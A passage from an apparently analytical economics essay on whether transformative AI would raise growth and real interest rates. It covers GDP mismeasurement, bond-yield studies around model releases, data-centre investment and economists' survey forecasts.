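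Imas calls investing half of output unrealistic unless firms find many more profitable projects, but a country of geniuses should find many. Erdil and Besiroglu's model economy grows by 30% a year when it invests only 20% of its output in cheap AI workers and other capital. The slump therefore requires AI that can replace almost every worker but can't come up with much worth building. Owners might also want things that nobody can buy yet, such as a longer life.

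Transfers are the most direct remedy, but in Imas's example, where wages are 5% of income, the government would have to move about half of GDP from owners to workers every year to restore demand. Imas prefers a sovereign wealth fund that gives everyone a stake they can't sell, and points to Alaska's Permanent Fund as a precedent.

He concludes that AI will "probably not" make the economy shrink, because wages are unlikely to fall far enough to cause that before people find new things to buy and governments respond. But he expects weak demand to push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts.

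Demand could also be strong at first and weaken later. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* describes a model in which news that productivity will rise in a year immediately raises both output growth and inflation. That fits the United States in late 2026 better than a shortage of demand does, since inflation was above 3.5% and the Federal Reserve had just raised interest rates.

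Imas also discusses *Robots Are Us*, by Seth Benzell and colleagues, in which automation shrinks the economy by reducing saving. In the model, software lasts longer, so firms need fewer programmers, wages fall, and young workers save less for retirement. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8% and then falls to 4.2% below its starting point, while the stock of capital shrinks by 65%. Scarcer capital earns a higher return, so low growth of this kind would come with high interest rates. The economy doesn't shrink this way if people save enough.

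### What real GDP counts

Even if people do buy what AI makes, GDP growth weights each product's growth by its share of spending (Trammell 2026, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*). If a product accounts for 20% of spending, 1% more of it adds only 0.2% to real consumption. A free product has no share of spending, so it adds nothing however much people use it.

| What AI provides | What real GDP includes |
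|---|---|
| A free chatbot for households | Nothing directly |
| A paid chatbot for households | The price, but not any extra value to the user |
| A better product at the same price | The improvement, if statisticians adjust the price index for it |
| An entirely new product | Its sales, but usually not what buyers gain from being able to buy it at all |
| A tool used inside a firm | Any increase in what the firm produces for its customers |
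| A tool used in a government office | Very little, because statisticians mostly measure government output by its cost |

The last row matters if AI improves public services, because a tax office that did the same work with half the staff would have lower measured output.

A firm's use of free AI doesn't directly change GDP, even if statisticians count it. *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI* (Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik, 2026) gives the example of a salesperson who uses a chatbot to translate a question into a customer's native language. Counting the translation would raise the AI company's output and the inputs of the salesperson's firm by the same amount. If better service leads to more sales, GDP already includes them.

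GDP can also fall when a free product replaces a paid one. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why traditional economic measures miss billions in value* gives the example of WhatsApp, which replaced paid text messages. But customers can spend the money they save on something else, so total GDP need not fall when one industry loses revenue.

### A cheap cure

Suppose a disease affects two million Americans and kills 100,000 of them each year. Care costs $100,000 per patient each year, or $200 billion in total, about 0.6% of GDP. AI scientists then discover a pill that controls the disease for $5,000 per patient each year, or $10 billion in total. The effect on GDP depends on what the people who used to provide the care do next and on how statisticians classify the pill.

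| Former carers | How statisticians treat the pill | Change in real GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Find no other work | As a new product | –0.6% |
| Produce equally valuable things elsewhere | As a new product | About zero |
| Produce equally valuable things elsewhere | As the old treatment at a much lower price | +0.6% |

The benefit to patients is much larger. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses the US Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million for the value of a statistical life, which is based on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. At that value, preventing 100,000 deaths a year is worth about $1.4 trillion, or more than 4% of GDP. None of this benefit appears in the table. GDP *per person* could even fall slightly, because the survivors would add to the population and many would be retired.

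Trammell and Jones mention the banker Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously rich but died of an infection in 1836. Antibiotics might have saved him, but they didn't exist yet. More of the goods that did exist would have been of little use to him.

### How much the statistics have missed

Economists have two main ways to value free digital products. Nakamura and colleagues use the cost of providing them, which is close to how GDP treats other products. Others estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. In *GDP-B* (2023), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used choice experiments to estimate this surplus for Facebook and smartphone cameras. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* asks people whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for various sums of money. It estimates the surplus from these tools in the United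 States at $183 billion in July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

| Missing item | Effect on yearly growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Free media and information, 1995–2022 (Nakamura and colleagues) | 0.09 |
| Free media and information, including AI, 2022–2025 (Nakamura and colleagues) | 0.22 |
| Facebook (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 0.05–0.11 |
| Better smartphones (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 0.63 |
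| Surplus from generative AI, July 2025 to July 2026 (from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's figures) | about 0.2 |

The effects are small partly because free digital content is still a small part of the economy. Nakamura and colleagues estimate that the price of AI-made content fell 41% a year relative to other prices between 2022 and 2025. But all free digital content makes up only about 3% of the economy by their measure, even though Americans spend nearly a third of their time online.

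The largest estimates in the table and the hidden investment from the J-curve, about 0.3 points a year, add up to nearly 1.5 points a year. This total is only a rough guide because the estimates cover different periods and partly overlap. If actual growth were 10% and the official rate were 2%, the error would be eight points a year. After 15 years of this, people's real incomes would be three times as high as the statistics showed.

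Economists have already debated whether GDP statistics missed much of the internet's value. *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (Syverson, 2016) reports that US productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% in 2005–2015. Without the slowdown, GDP would have been about $3 trillion higher, or $9,200 per person. Even the largest estimate of the value of free digital services, which some people suspected explained the gap, was less than a third of that amount. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, in research published by Brookings, found that mismeasurement predated the slowdown and hadn't become worse. A constant error can't explain a change in growth, so mismeasurement could hide faster growth from AI only if AI made the statistics much less accurate than they already are.

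### Could AI make the error much larger?

A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist alongside low measured growth if most of its benefits came as free products, better health or new goods. For example, two cures a year on the scale of the one above would be worth more than 8% of GDP but would have almost no effect on measured growth.

Trammell adds a problem that better surveys can't solve. Suppose people consume only food, which grows by 5% a year, until somebody invents the string quartet. Performances grow by only 1% a year. As food becomes abundant, people spend more of their money on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1%. This is the Baumol effect again, but here the slow-growing product makes people better off, because they have music as well as the food they had before. If nobody had invented the string quartet, GDP would eventually be higher even though people would be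 worse off.

With enough new products, output of everything that exists today could grow explosively without GDP doing the same. If AI-made products grew by 50% a year but took only 2% of spending, and everything else grew by 1%, measured growth would be about 2%. People spend little on abundant things because another unit is worth little to them, so the low weight is partly justified. GDP misses much more when the product is new and valuable, like the antibiotics that could have saved Nathan Rothschild.

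Trammell still thinks there is an even chance that GDP growth will eventually peak at more than ten times its current rate. A country of geniuses would produce more than cures and free software, and robots that could build houses or cars cheaply would raise measured GDP. GDP statistics could plausibly miss several percentage points of growth, especially in a decade of medical breakthroughs, but they would miss eight points for 15 years only if AI left most ordinary production almost unchanged.

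Trammell and Jones estimate that an American's expected lifetime well-being has risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations based on consumption show it roughly doubling. The difference suggests that the conventional calculations have missed about one percentage point of annual growth in living standards. The estimate is very sensitive to the interest rate used. If the correct rate were four points above the Treasury bill rate, well-being would have fallen by more than half.

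### Which growth matters for interest rates

Forecasts such as Amodei's 10–20% refer to GDP, so "low growth" in this dispute should mean low growth of real GDP per person. GDP also matters for government debt, because governments can't tax the benefit people get from being cured of a disease. But low GDP growth wouldn't prove AI had done little for people. A country of geniuses could coexist with 2% GDP growth much more easily than with equally slow improvement in people's lives.

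Neither measure determines interest rates by itself. Trammell and Jones use a more general form of the Ramsey rule:

interest rate = impatience + rate at which an extra dollar loses value to people.

GDP growth is a good guide to the last term when people get more of the same things. It is a poor guide in other cases:

- If free AI replaces lessons or legal advice that people used to pay for, they need their money less. Interest rates can rise even though GDP doesn't.
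- If AI creates new things worth buying, as in Decker's argument, money stays useful, and interest rates can remain low while living standards rise quickly.
- If a cure lengthens people's lives, they have more years to pay for and may save more, as people in Malawi did after the new AIDS treatment arrived. That would lower rates.

Real interest rates could also become harder to measure. In Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023), Cowen expects AI to make some prices, perhaps those of tutoring and medical diagnosis, fall much further than others. He also expects many people to avoid using AI for years. Suppose two neighbours own the same bond, which pays 5%. One uses AI tutors and doctors, and her cost of living falls by 3% a year, so she earns a real return of about 8%. The other distrusts AI, and his cost of living rises by 3% a year, so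 he earns only about 2%. An inflation-linked bond wouldn't remove the difference, because its payments follow an average price index rather than each neighbour's own cost of living.

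## What bond markets and the investment boom show

Bond yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models, although under the Ramsey rule they should rise if the models lead people to expect faster growth. Overall, yields have still risen a good deal since 2022. Technology companies are also spending on data centres at a rate that makes sense only if they expect AI to become far more productive.

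### Thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks later. A fall of that size adds about 2% to the price of a bond that pays out in 20 years.

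Most of the fall came in the 10 to 15 trading days before the release and the days just after it. An early start is plausible, because outside experts often try a model before the public can. Andrews and Farboodi therefore measure the change from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it.

These periods overlap heavily, since 16 of the 30 dates are in 2025. Their lengths add up to about 1,800 trading days, but the sample has only roughly 800, so the average day falls in more than two periods. If a day comes five days after one release and twelve days before another, Andrews and Farboodi treat that day's change in yields as the sum of two effects. This works well only if every release affects yields in a similar way, and they call it an imperfect solution.

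### Could it be a coincidence?

Many other things moved bond yields in these years, so Andrews and Farboodi use three tests to see whether chance could explain the result:

- **Random dates.** They draw 5,000 sets of made-up release dates, with the right number in each year, and count how often yields move as much around those.
- **Shifted yields.** They keep the real dates but slide the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. This allows for the possibility that one company's release prompts another's.
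- **Rankings.** They check whether yields fell most around the releases that did most to bring forward forecasts of general AI.

The forecasts come from a Metaculus question about when a company will announce a general AI system, which must pass a demanding Turing test and control a robot, among other things. The typical predicted date moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Andrews and Farboodi count a move closer as good news about AI progress.

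The table shows the probability of a result at least this strong if releases had no effect on yields. That probability is adjusted for the number of bond maturities tested.

| Test | Three weeks either side | Six weeks either side |
|---|---|---|
| Random dates, all releases | 4% | 13% |
| Shifted yields, all releases | 8% | 15% |
| Random dates, good news only | 0.7% | 4% |
| Shifted yields, good news only | 3% | 12% |
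| Rankings | 0.3% | 44% |

By the usual 5% standard, there is fairly good evidence that yields fell within three weeks of a release, especially after good news, but much weaker evidence that the fall lasted six weeks. No single release explains the result, but dropping two or three can make it statistically insignificant. One release date, 14 March 2023, is hard to interpret because GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

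If good news about AI lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but yields hardly changed around the other 13 releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these weren't bad news. On a different Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the good-news releases and by 0.5 points around the others. But almost all of that increase came in 2022 and 2023. The probability was above 95% after that, so this explains little about later releases.

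### What a lower yield could mean

To interpret the fall, Andrews and Farboodi use a simple model in which

change in long-term real rate = γ × change in expected consumption growth + change in the yearly probability of an extreme outcome.

The average release lowered the long-term rate by about 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates. If γ is 2, investors might have lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 points. They might instead have lowered their estimate of the yearly probability of an extreme outcome (human extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 points, or lowered both by smaller amounts.

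Over 30 releases, this adds up to a drop of 1.5 percentage points in expected growth or 2.9 points in yearly risk. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress persuaded investors to cut their growth forecasts by most of the usual 2%. Andrews and Farboodi call their own estimates surprisingly large and their model's assumptions implausible.

Long-term ordinary bonds gained more than inflation-linked bonds, so a change in the risk of an extreme outcome can't be the whole explanation. Neither kind would be worth anything after such an outcome, so a lower risk should raise both prices by the same percentage. Ordinary bonds may have gained more because investors also expected less inflation.

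Yields could also have fallen because investors expected anxious workers or rich owners to save more, or expected US government debt to become safer. All of these explanations are compatible with faster growth. The evidence counts slightly against the safer-debt explanation, because the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear fall around model releases. The fall in corporate bond yields also counts slightly against it, although good news about AI could have made companies safer too. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

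In the same study, neither the S&P 500 nor shares in the chipmaker Nvidia responded clearly to the releases, which makes the puzzle harder. A release that changes what investors expect of the whole economy should move Nvidia's shares more than Treasury bonds. But Nvidia's shares also fluctuate far more from day to day, so a real effect would be harder to detect.

### Open and closed models

All the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company that made them. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download, modify and run. Its sample has 24 closed and 23 open models.

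| Change in 30-year yield by 15 trading days after release | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury bonds | 0.13–0.18 points lower | 0.11–0.15 points higher |
| Inflation-linked bonds | 0.07–0.10 points lower | 0.07–0.09 points higher |

The two effects roughly cancel out, so AI releases as a whole seem to have had little effect on yields. The statistical evidence for a difference between open and closed models is stronger than the evidence for a rise around open models alone. In some tests, that rise is hard to distinguish from chance.

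Björkegren suggests that open models may let many more firms invest in AI, which would increase borrowing. Investors may also expect open models to bring faster growth or more danger. But open and closed models use much the same technology, so it would be odd if one raised long-run growth expectations and the other lowered them by a similar amount. Differences in who profits from AI, or who has to borrow to use it, seem a more promising explanation. Release dates might also have coincided with other news.

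The two studies disagree about how yields relate to AI forecasts. Björkegren finds no clear difference in how yields moved between releases that brought Metaculus's forecast date for general AI closer and those that pushed it further away. This may be because he includes open models, which have the opposite effect. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, yields still fall around good news, but the result is less statistically significant.

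The investment firm PIMCO did a simpler, non-academic analysis. It added up the changes in the five-year, five-year forward real rate on 43 days when major models came out. The rate fell by about one percentage point in total on those days and rose by about two points on all other days combined, for a net rise of about one point since January 2023.

The average fall is only 0.023 points per release day. PIMCO doesn't report how likely this is to be chance. As a rough check, if the rate typically moves by 0.06 points a day, 43 randomly chosen days would typically add up to a change of about 0.4 points in either direction, so a total of one point would be unusual but not astonishing. PIMCO also estimates that about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases came from a lower term premium, so at most half reflects lower expected short-term rates.

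### Why yields rose anyway

A fall in yields around AI releases is compatible with a rise over the whole period, because other factors, possibly including AI investment, could have pushed yields up on the other days. Companies announce data centres and sign chip contracts throughout the year, and none of these studies measures how yields react to that news.

Current inflation can explain only a little of the 1.6-point rise in the 30-year inflation-linked yield since the end of 2022. If the Federal Reserve kept short-term real rates two points higher than usual for three years to bring inflation down, their average over 30 years would rise by 0.2 points.

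Government deficits are a more likely cause of the rise, though perhaps not of all of it. Gómez-Cram, Kung and Lustig's study of official cost estimates implies that raising 10-year yields by one percentage point would take a lasting increase in deficits of more than 14% of GDP, or about 5% of GDP if yields reacted as strongly as they did to emergency spending. Investors may have expected much of the new spending before the official estimates came out, in which case the true effect of deficits on yields is larger.

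Some of the rise in long-term yields is probably a higher term premium, which investors might demand because of government debt or because the future has become less certain. That part of the rise isn't evidence about growth, and nobody can measure it directly.

AI investment might explain some of the rest. The table gives figures from Wachter and Wachter for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The 2026 figure combines company forecasts with an analysts' estimate for Microsoft, and the 2027 figure is Wachter and Wachter's own estimate.

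| Year | Capital spending, in billions | Compared with US GDP | Compared with US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | $226 | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | $381 | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 | 3.4% | 19.2% |

Telecommunications spending peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. The percentages for the five companies are somewhat too high because they compare worldwide spending with the US economy, but the increase is still very large.

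The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) reports that total US private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, because housing and some other construction have shrunk while data centres have grown. Cristina Arellano, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, says AI is raising the neutral rate for now, but other changes offset much of the effect.

Total investment could stay flat even if AI were raising interest rates. If people save no more than before, money for data centres has to come from what other borrowers would have used, and higher rates lead some of them not to borrow. A family that postpones buying a house because mortgages are expensive may be freeing savings for a data centre. But mortgages may also be expensive because the Federal Reserve is fighting inflation, which the Minneapolis Fed also mentions. The investment figures alone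 can't separate the two explanations.

Arellano gives another reason to expect a modest effect. Technology accounts for about 15% of US output but only 7% of consumption, and the Ramsey rule depends on consumption growth. If the technology sector grew ten points faster, total output would grow about 1.5 points faster but consumption only about 0.7 points. With γ at 1, the neutral rate would rise by 0.7 points.

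### What the companies seem to expect

Wachter and Wachter work backwards from the spending to the productivity gain that would justify it. They assume that companies invest until another dollar of data centres is only just worth its cost. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Before the boom, the five companies spent about $155 billion a year. If this only replaced equipment that wore out, and a quarter wears out each year, they had about $620 billion of capital.
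2. From 2024 to 2027 they will spend $2,452 billion, of which part replaces worn-out equipment and the rest expands the stock.
3. If AI becomes *B* times as productive, companies want *B* times as much capital. Total spending over the four years is then 620 × (1.75*B* – 0.75).
4. Setting this equal to 2,452 gives *B* = 2.7.

So the spending makes sense if demand for AI capital is now 2.7 times what it was in 2022. About three quarters of the $2,452 billion is forecasts and estimates for 2026 and 2027. If spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, *B* would be 2.4 instead of 2.7.

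One such gain in a small sector adds little to GDP. Wachter and Wachter therefore allow for further gains of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and another in 2030. They choose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so the probabilities in the next table are assumptions.

| Further gains by 2030 | Probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Extra growth per year, 2024–2030 | AI's share of output |
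|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.8 points | 19% |
| Two | 25% | 58% | 8.3 points | 39% |

Even the growth in the first row is much more than some economists expect from AI, but only the last row would bring total growth to about 10% a year, including ordinary growth of 2%. Wachter and Wachter also compare their results with Amodei's country of geniuses, which they represent as 300 million extra workers, each producing $175,000 a year. Those workers would add $52 trillion a year, about 22 times what they think the AI sector will produce at the end of 2027. Reaching that level would take three more gains, one more than in their most extreme scenario. Current spending is therefore consistent with a large AI boom, but it would make sense for companies to spend much more if they were certain that the geniuses were about to arrive.

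The comparison probably overstates the geniuses' productivity, because 300 million new workers would compete with one another and with people. If their work is assumed to be worth less, fewer gains would be enough.

Wachter and Wachter's forecast of long-term growth of about 7% a year has a weaker basis, because it comes from share prices rather than investment. The S&P 500's dividend yield is about 1.06%, so if investors want a real return of about 8%, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter get the 8% by adding a 5% premium for the risk of shares to a TIPS yield of 2.7%. A premium of 3.5%, which their own model gives in the long run, would reduce the implied growth to about 5%. Counting share buybacks would also lower it.

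The 7% also applies only to the AI sector at first. The whole economy would approach that rate as AI came to dominate output, which could take decades.

Wachter and Wachter think a boom could happen without being visible in bond yields. They predict that the safe rate will rise by half a percentage point once AI makes up nearly all of the economy. If AI's share instead stays at its 2030 level, the rise is 0.2 to 0.6 points, depending on the scenario. They also say a stronger government budget could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of the rise in Treasury yields. Other influences on yields could easily mask a rise that small, so an investor could believe their growth forecast and still buy Treasury bonds at about 3%.

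All of this assumes that the companies are investing sensibly. Wachter and Wachter accept that the boom could be a bubble, like the one in fibre-optic networks in the late 1990s. The companies could also be investing too much because each hopes to win most of the market. To allow for that, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor. The required gain in productivity still ranges from 2.0 times for Amazon to 6.1 times for Oracle, so competition to win the market can't by itself explain the spending. But the calculation measures what executives believe, and Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the gain isn't yet visible in productivity data.

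### High rates before the payoff

The investment boom shows how modest growth can coincide with high real interest rates. Suppose companies want to spend an extra 2% of GDP on data centres that won't raise output for five years, and the country is already using nearly all its workers and machines. Somebody has to consume or invest less in the meantime. Interest rates rise until enough people save more, postpone a new house or borrow less for other purposes. Foreign lenders can reduce the rise by supplying some of the money.

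Optimistic households make the shortage worse. Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argued in May 2026 that people who expect productivity to grow faster will spend some of their future income now. Shareholders may do the same when AI companies' share prices rise. In the St. Louis Fed's model, how much this optimism raises inflation depends on the central bank's response.

This is a fairly good description of the United States in late 2026, which has moderate growth, high inflation and high long-term real yields. It requires only a widespread belief that something valuable is coming, not a country of geniuses. The Chicago Fed calculates that productivity growth has already risen from an average of 1.1% a year in 2011–2019 to 2.5% in 2023–2026, but nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI.

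In standard models, high real rates and low growth coexist only temporarily. If the data centres pay off, growth rises; otherwise, companies stop building them and rates fall. A long delay could prolong this period, especially if companies have to replace a quarter of their chips every year while they wait. But for real rates to stay high for decades with 2% growth, something else has to keep them high, such as large deficits or investors demanding more compensation for risk.

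### Should AI mean lower policy rates?

Central bankers also disagree about AI and interest rates, but mainly about the policy rate. Kevin Warsh, who became chair of the Federal Reserve in 2026, expects a productivity boom that allows fast growth without inflation. He argues that this could make room for lower policy rates, according to *From AI productivity to disinflation* (Thiagarajan, Mocuta and Im, 2026). If firms can produce more with the same staff, their costs fall, and the central bank has less reason to restrain spending.

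The usual reply is that the same boom would raise the neutral rate. Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026) says both faster productivity growth and higher capital spending would have this effect. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) quote a fuller version from Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr, who expects firms to invest more and households to save less because they anticipate higher wages.

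Goolsbee's argument implies that the central bank has more room to cut interest rates when a productivity improvement is a surprise than when people have already started to spend the expected gains. *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality* is a speech in which the St. Louis Fed's president makes a similar argument. He calls himself an optimist about AI but thinks the data don't yet show that faster productivity growth will last, whereas demand for electricity, memory chips and data centres has already risen.

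Warsh and Barr could both be right. A common guide for central banks, the Taylor rule, says that when the economy is at full capacity,

policy rate = neutral real rate + inflation + half of (inflation – 2%).

Suppose AI raises the neutral rate from 1% to 2% and lowers inflation from 3.6% to 2.6%. These numbers are only an illustration.

| | Neutral real rate | Inflation | Policy rate | Policy rate minus inflation |
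|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1% | 3.6% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| After | 2% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 2.3% |

If the central bank cuts its rate by half a point, as Warsh would like, but inflation falls by more than that, borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms. A lower policy rate would therefore be poor evidence that AI had reduced real interest rates, and a higher one could just reflect higher inflation.

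The Federal Reserve also cannot choose the real rate for the next 30 years. If it held its policy rate below neutral for long, people would borrow and spend too much, and inflation would rise. The long-run real rate depends on how much people want to save and how much firms want to invest, which is what the economists disagree about.

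## What forecasters expect and what they have bet

Bond prices and data-centre spending are indirect evidence of what people expect from AI. Forecasters give numbers, but a single growth forecast can hide two separate judgements:

chance of fast growth by a date = chance that the AI exists by then × chance of fast growth if it does.

This leaves out fast growth from any other cause, which is unlikely in a country as rich as the United States.

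Suppose two economists both see a 50% chance of a country of geniuses by 2033. If it arrives, one sees a 10% chance that it brings fast growth and the other sees a 60% chance. Their forecasts of fast growth are then 5% and 30%, although they agree about how likely the technology is. If a new model's release left both certain that the geniuses would arrive, their forecasts would rise to 10% and 60%, and the gap would double from 25 to 50 percentage points. A third economist who sees only a 10% chance of the geniuses arriving, but a 50% chance of fast growth if they do, would also forecast 5%, mainly because she doubts the technology will arrive, whereas the first economist mainly doubts its effect on growth.

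### What economists expect if AI advances quickly

Karger of the Chicago Fed, Kuusela of the Forecasting Research Institute and their colleagues asked about the two judgements separately in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public.

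In the survey's "rapid" scenario, AI systems surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030. They compress years of research into months or days, and outperform every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent. Robots can help in any home or factory. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Unlike Amodei's definition, the scenario includes capable robots and doesn't require Nobel-level talent in most fields.

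On average, the economists gave this scenario a 14% chance and gave a milder but still impressive scenario a 47% chance. The table shows each group's median forecast of total GDP growth, averaged over five years.

| Group | 2045–2049, all things considered | 2025–2029, with rapid AI | 2045–2049, with rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
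| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

This is the most direct evidence that economists think such AI is compatible with fairly modest growth. The median economist who became certain of rapid AI would raise their forecast of long-run growth by only about one percentage point. Even the AI experts' forecast of 5.3% is only about half of 10%, the low end of Amodei's suggested range of 10–20%. Still, 3.5% would be a good outcome by historical standards. Total GDP grew by about 4.1% a year in the boom of 1951–1973, when the population was growing faster than now.

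There is a good deal of uncertainty around the medians. If AI progress is rapid, the typical economist saw a 10% chance of growth below 1% in the late 2040s and a 10% chance of growth above 7%. Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' answers for this scenario and found a 10% chance of growth above 8.4%. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid AI gives only about a 1.4% chance of both rapid AI and growth above 8.4%.

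Karger and colleagues find that the economists they surveyed disagree about long-run outcomes more because they differ over what rapid AI would do to the economy than because they differ over how likely it is. Their estimates of that likelihood still vary widely, with the middle half falling between about 7% and 20%. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, saying that people disagree mainly about how good AI will get and much less about the economics.

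The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow and uneven adoption, and they often compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. In the rapid-AI scenario, their median forecast is that workers will use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, after 20 years of cheap, superhuman AI. The 2050 figure may understate AI's role because jobs that AI takes over completely no longer have working hours to count. Even so, some respondents may have nominally accepted the scenario but forecast an economy much like the present one.

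The choice of dates could also hide a boom. The first period ends before the rapid-AI systems have to exist, and the second begins about 15 years after. If growth reached 10% in the 2030s and then faded, neither answer would show it. The sample isn't ideal either, since only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and just two of those came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists.

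### What the survey implies for interest rates

Karger and colleagues don't summarise forecasts of interest rates, but their growth forecasts allow a rough estimate. If rapid AI adds one percentage point to growth, real rates would rise by about half a point on Chow and colleagues' survey evidence, or by one point if γ is 1. A 14% chance of rapid AI would therefore add only about 0.1 points to long-term yields today, so an investor with the median economist's views could buy Treasury bonds at current yields without thinking much about AI.

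The employment forecasts are gloomier than the growth forecasts. If AI advances rapidly, the median economist expects the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Workers' share of income is also forecast to drop from 55% to 45%.

However, the economists expect median household income to rise even with rapid AI, from about $81,000 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050, after inflation. That is growth of only 0.8% a year in an economy growing by more than 3%, so most of the gains would go to richer households. This split is much milder than the one in Maresca's 2026 model, where workers expect to lose most of their pay and rush into safe assets. The milder split could hold interest rates down a little, though probably not to zero.

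### Official projections and an early low estimate

Most official forecasters expect even less. Karger and colleagues compare their economists' forecast of 2.5% growth in 2025–2029 with nine others, all made in early 2026 or earlier. Eight of them, including those of the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve, are between 1.9% and 2.1%. The ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8%. For the late 2040s, the Congressional Budget Office and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, project growth of 1.3% to 1.6%.

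Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is among the lowest. He calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, because he thought most of the tasks AI could affect had low value, could not yet be automated reliably, or both. Epoch AI describes him as expecting a gain of less than 2% of GDP over ten years.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* shows how much such estimates depend on the assumed gain per task. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) measured how much faster people finished professional tasks with newer models, and found that each year of progress cut the time by 8%. It then multiplied three numbers:

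If 19.9% of tasks are exposed to AI, labour accounts for 57% of their cost, and the average gain in productivity is 175%, multiplying the three figures gives an overall productivity gain of about 20% over ten years.

This result is too high because it treats a 175% gain in productivity as a 175% cut in cost. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 64% less time for each task, and using that figure lowers the total to about 7%. The calculation also assumes that automating every exposed task is profitable. But 7% is still ten times Acemoglu's figure, which suggests that his estimate reflects the AI of 2024 more than a country of geniuses.

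Acemoglu himself has acknowledged this possibility. In a comment for the Kent Clark Center, which polls leading economists, he cited "huge uncertainty" and said that future systems could be much better, but that organisations would need time to adopt them. Some estimates are still low. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by only 1.5% by 2035.

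### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) wrote *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* for Anthropic. In it, they work out what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy by 2030, but they attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Their model, like Jones's earlier work, treats tasks as hard to substitute for one another (σ = 0.5).

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
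|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | over 100% |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Return on capital after wear and tear | 6.6% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

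Multiplying the first two rows shows that people use AI for 4%, 12% or 30% of the work they do today, depending on the scenario. None of the scenarios includes robots, so AI in the extreme one is less capable in that respect than in the survey's rapid scenario. Yet growth in the extreme scenario is more than four times what the median economist expects with rapid AI.

Much of that gap exists because the extreme scenario assumes that nearly all of the gain arrives within three and a half years. If the same 32% gain took 20 years, it would add 1.4 points a year to ordinary growth of 2%. Growth would then be 3.4%, almost exactly the economists' long-run median. This comparison makes the economists' forecast look better than it should, because AI would presumably keep improving and spreading over those 20 years.

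In the scenarios, the return on capital rises by less than two points even with growth of 15%. But Korinek and colleagues assume how readily people supply capital and leave out the Ramsey effect, which they acknowledge could raise the return substantially. The scenarios therefore don't show that such growth needs only slightly higher interest rates. With γ at 1, an expected lasting rise in growth from 2% to 15% would push real rates up by about 13 points.

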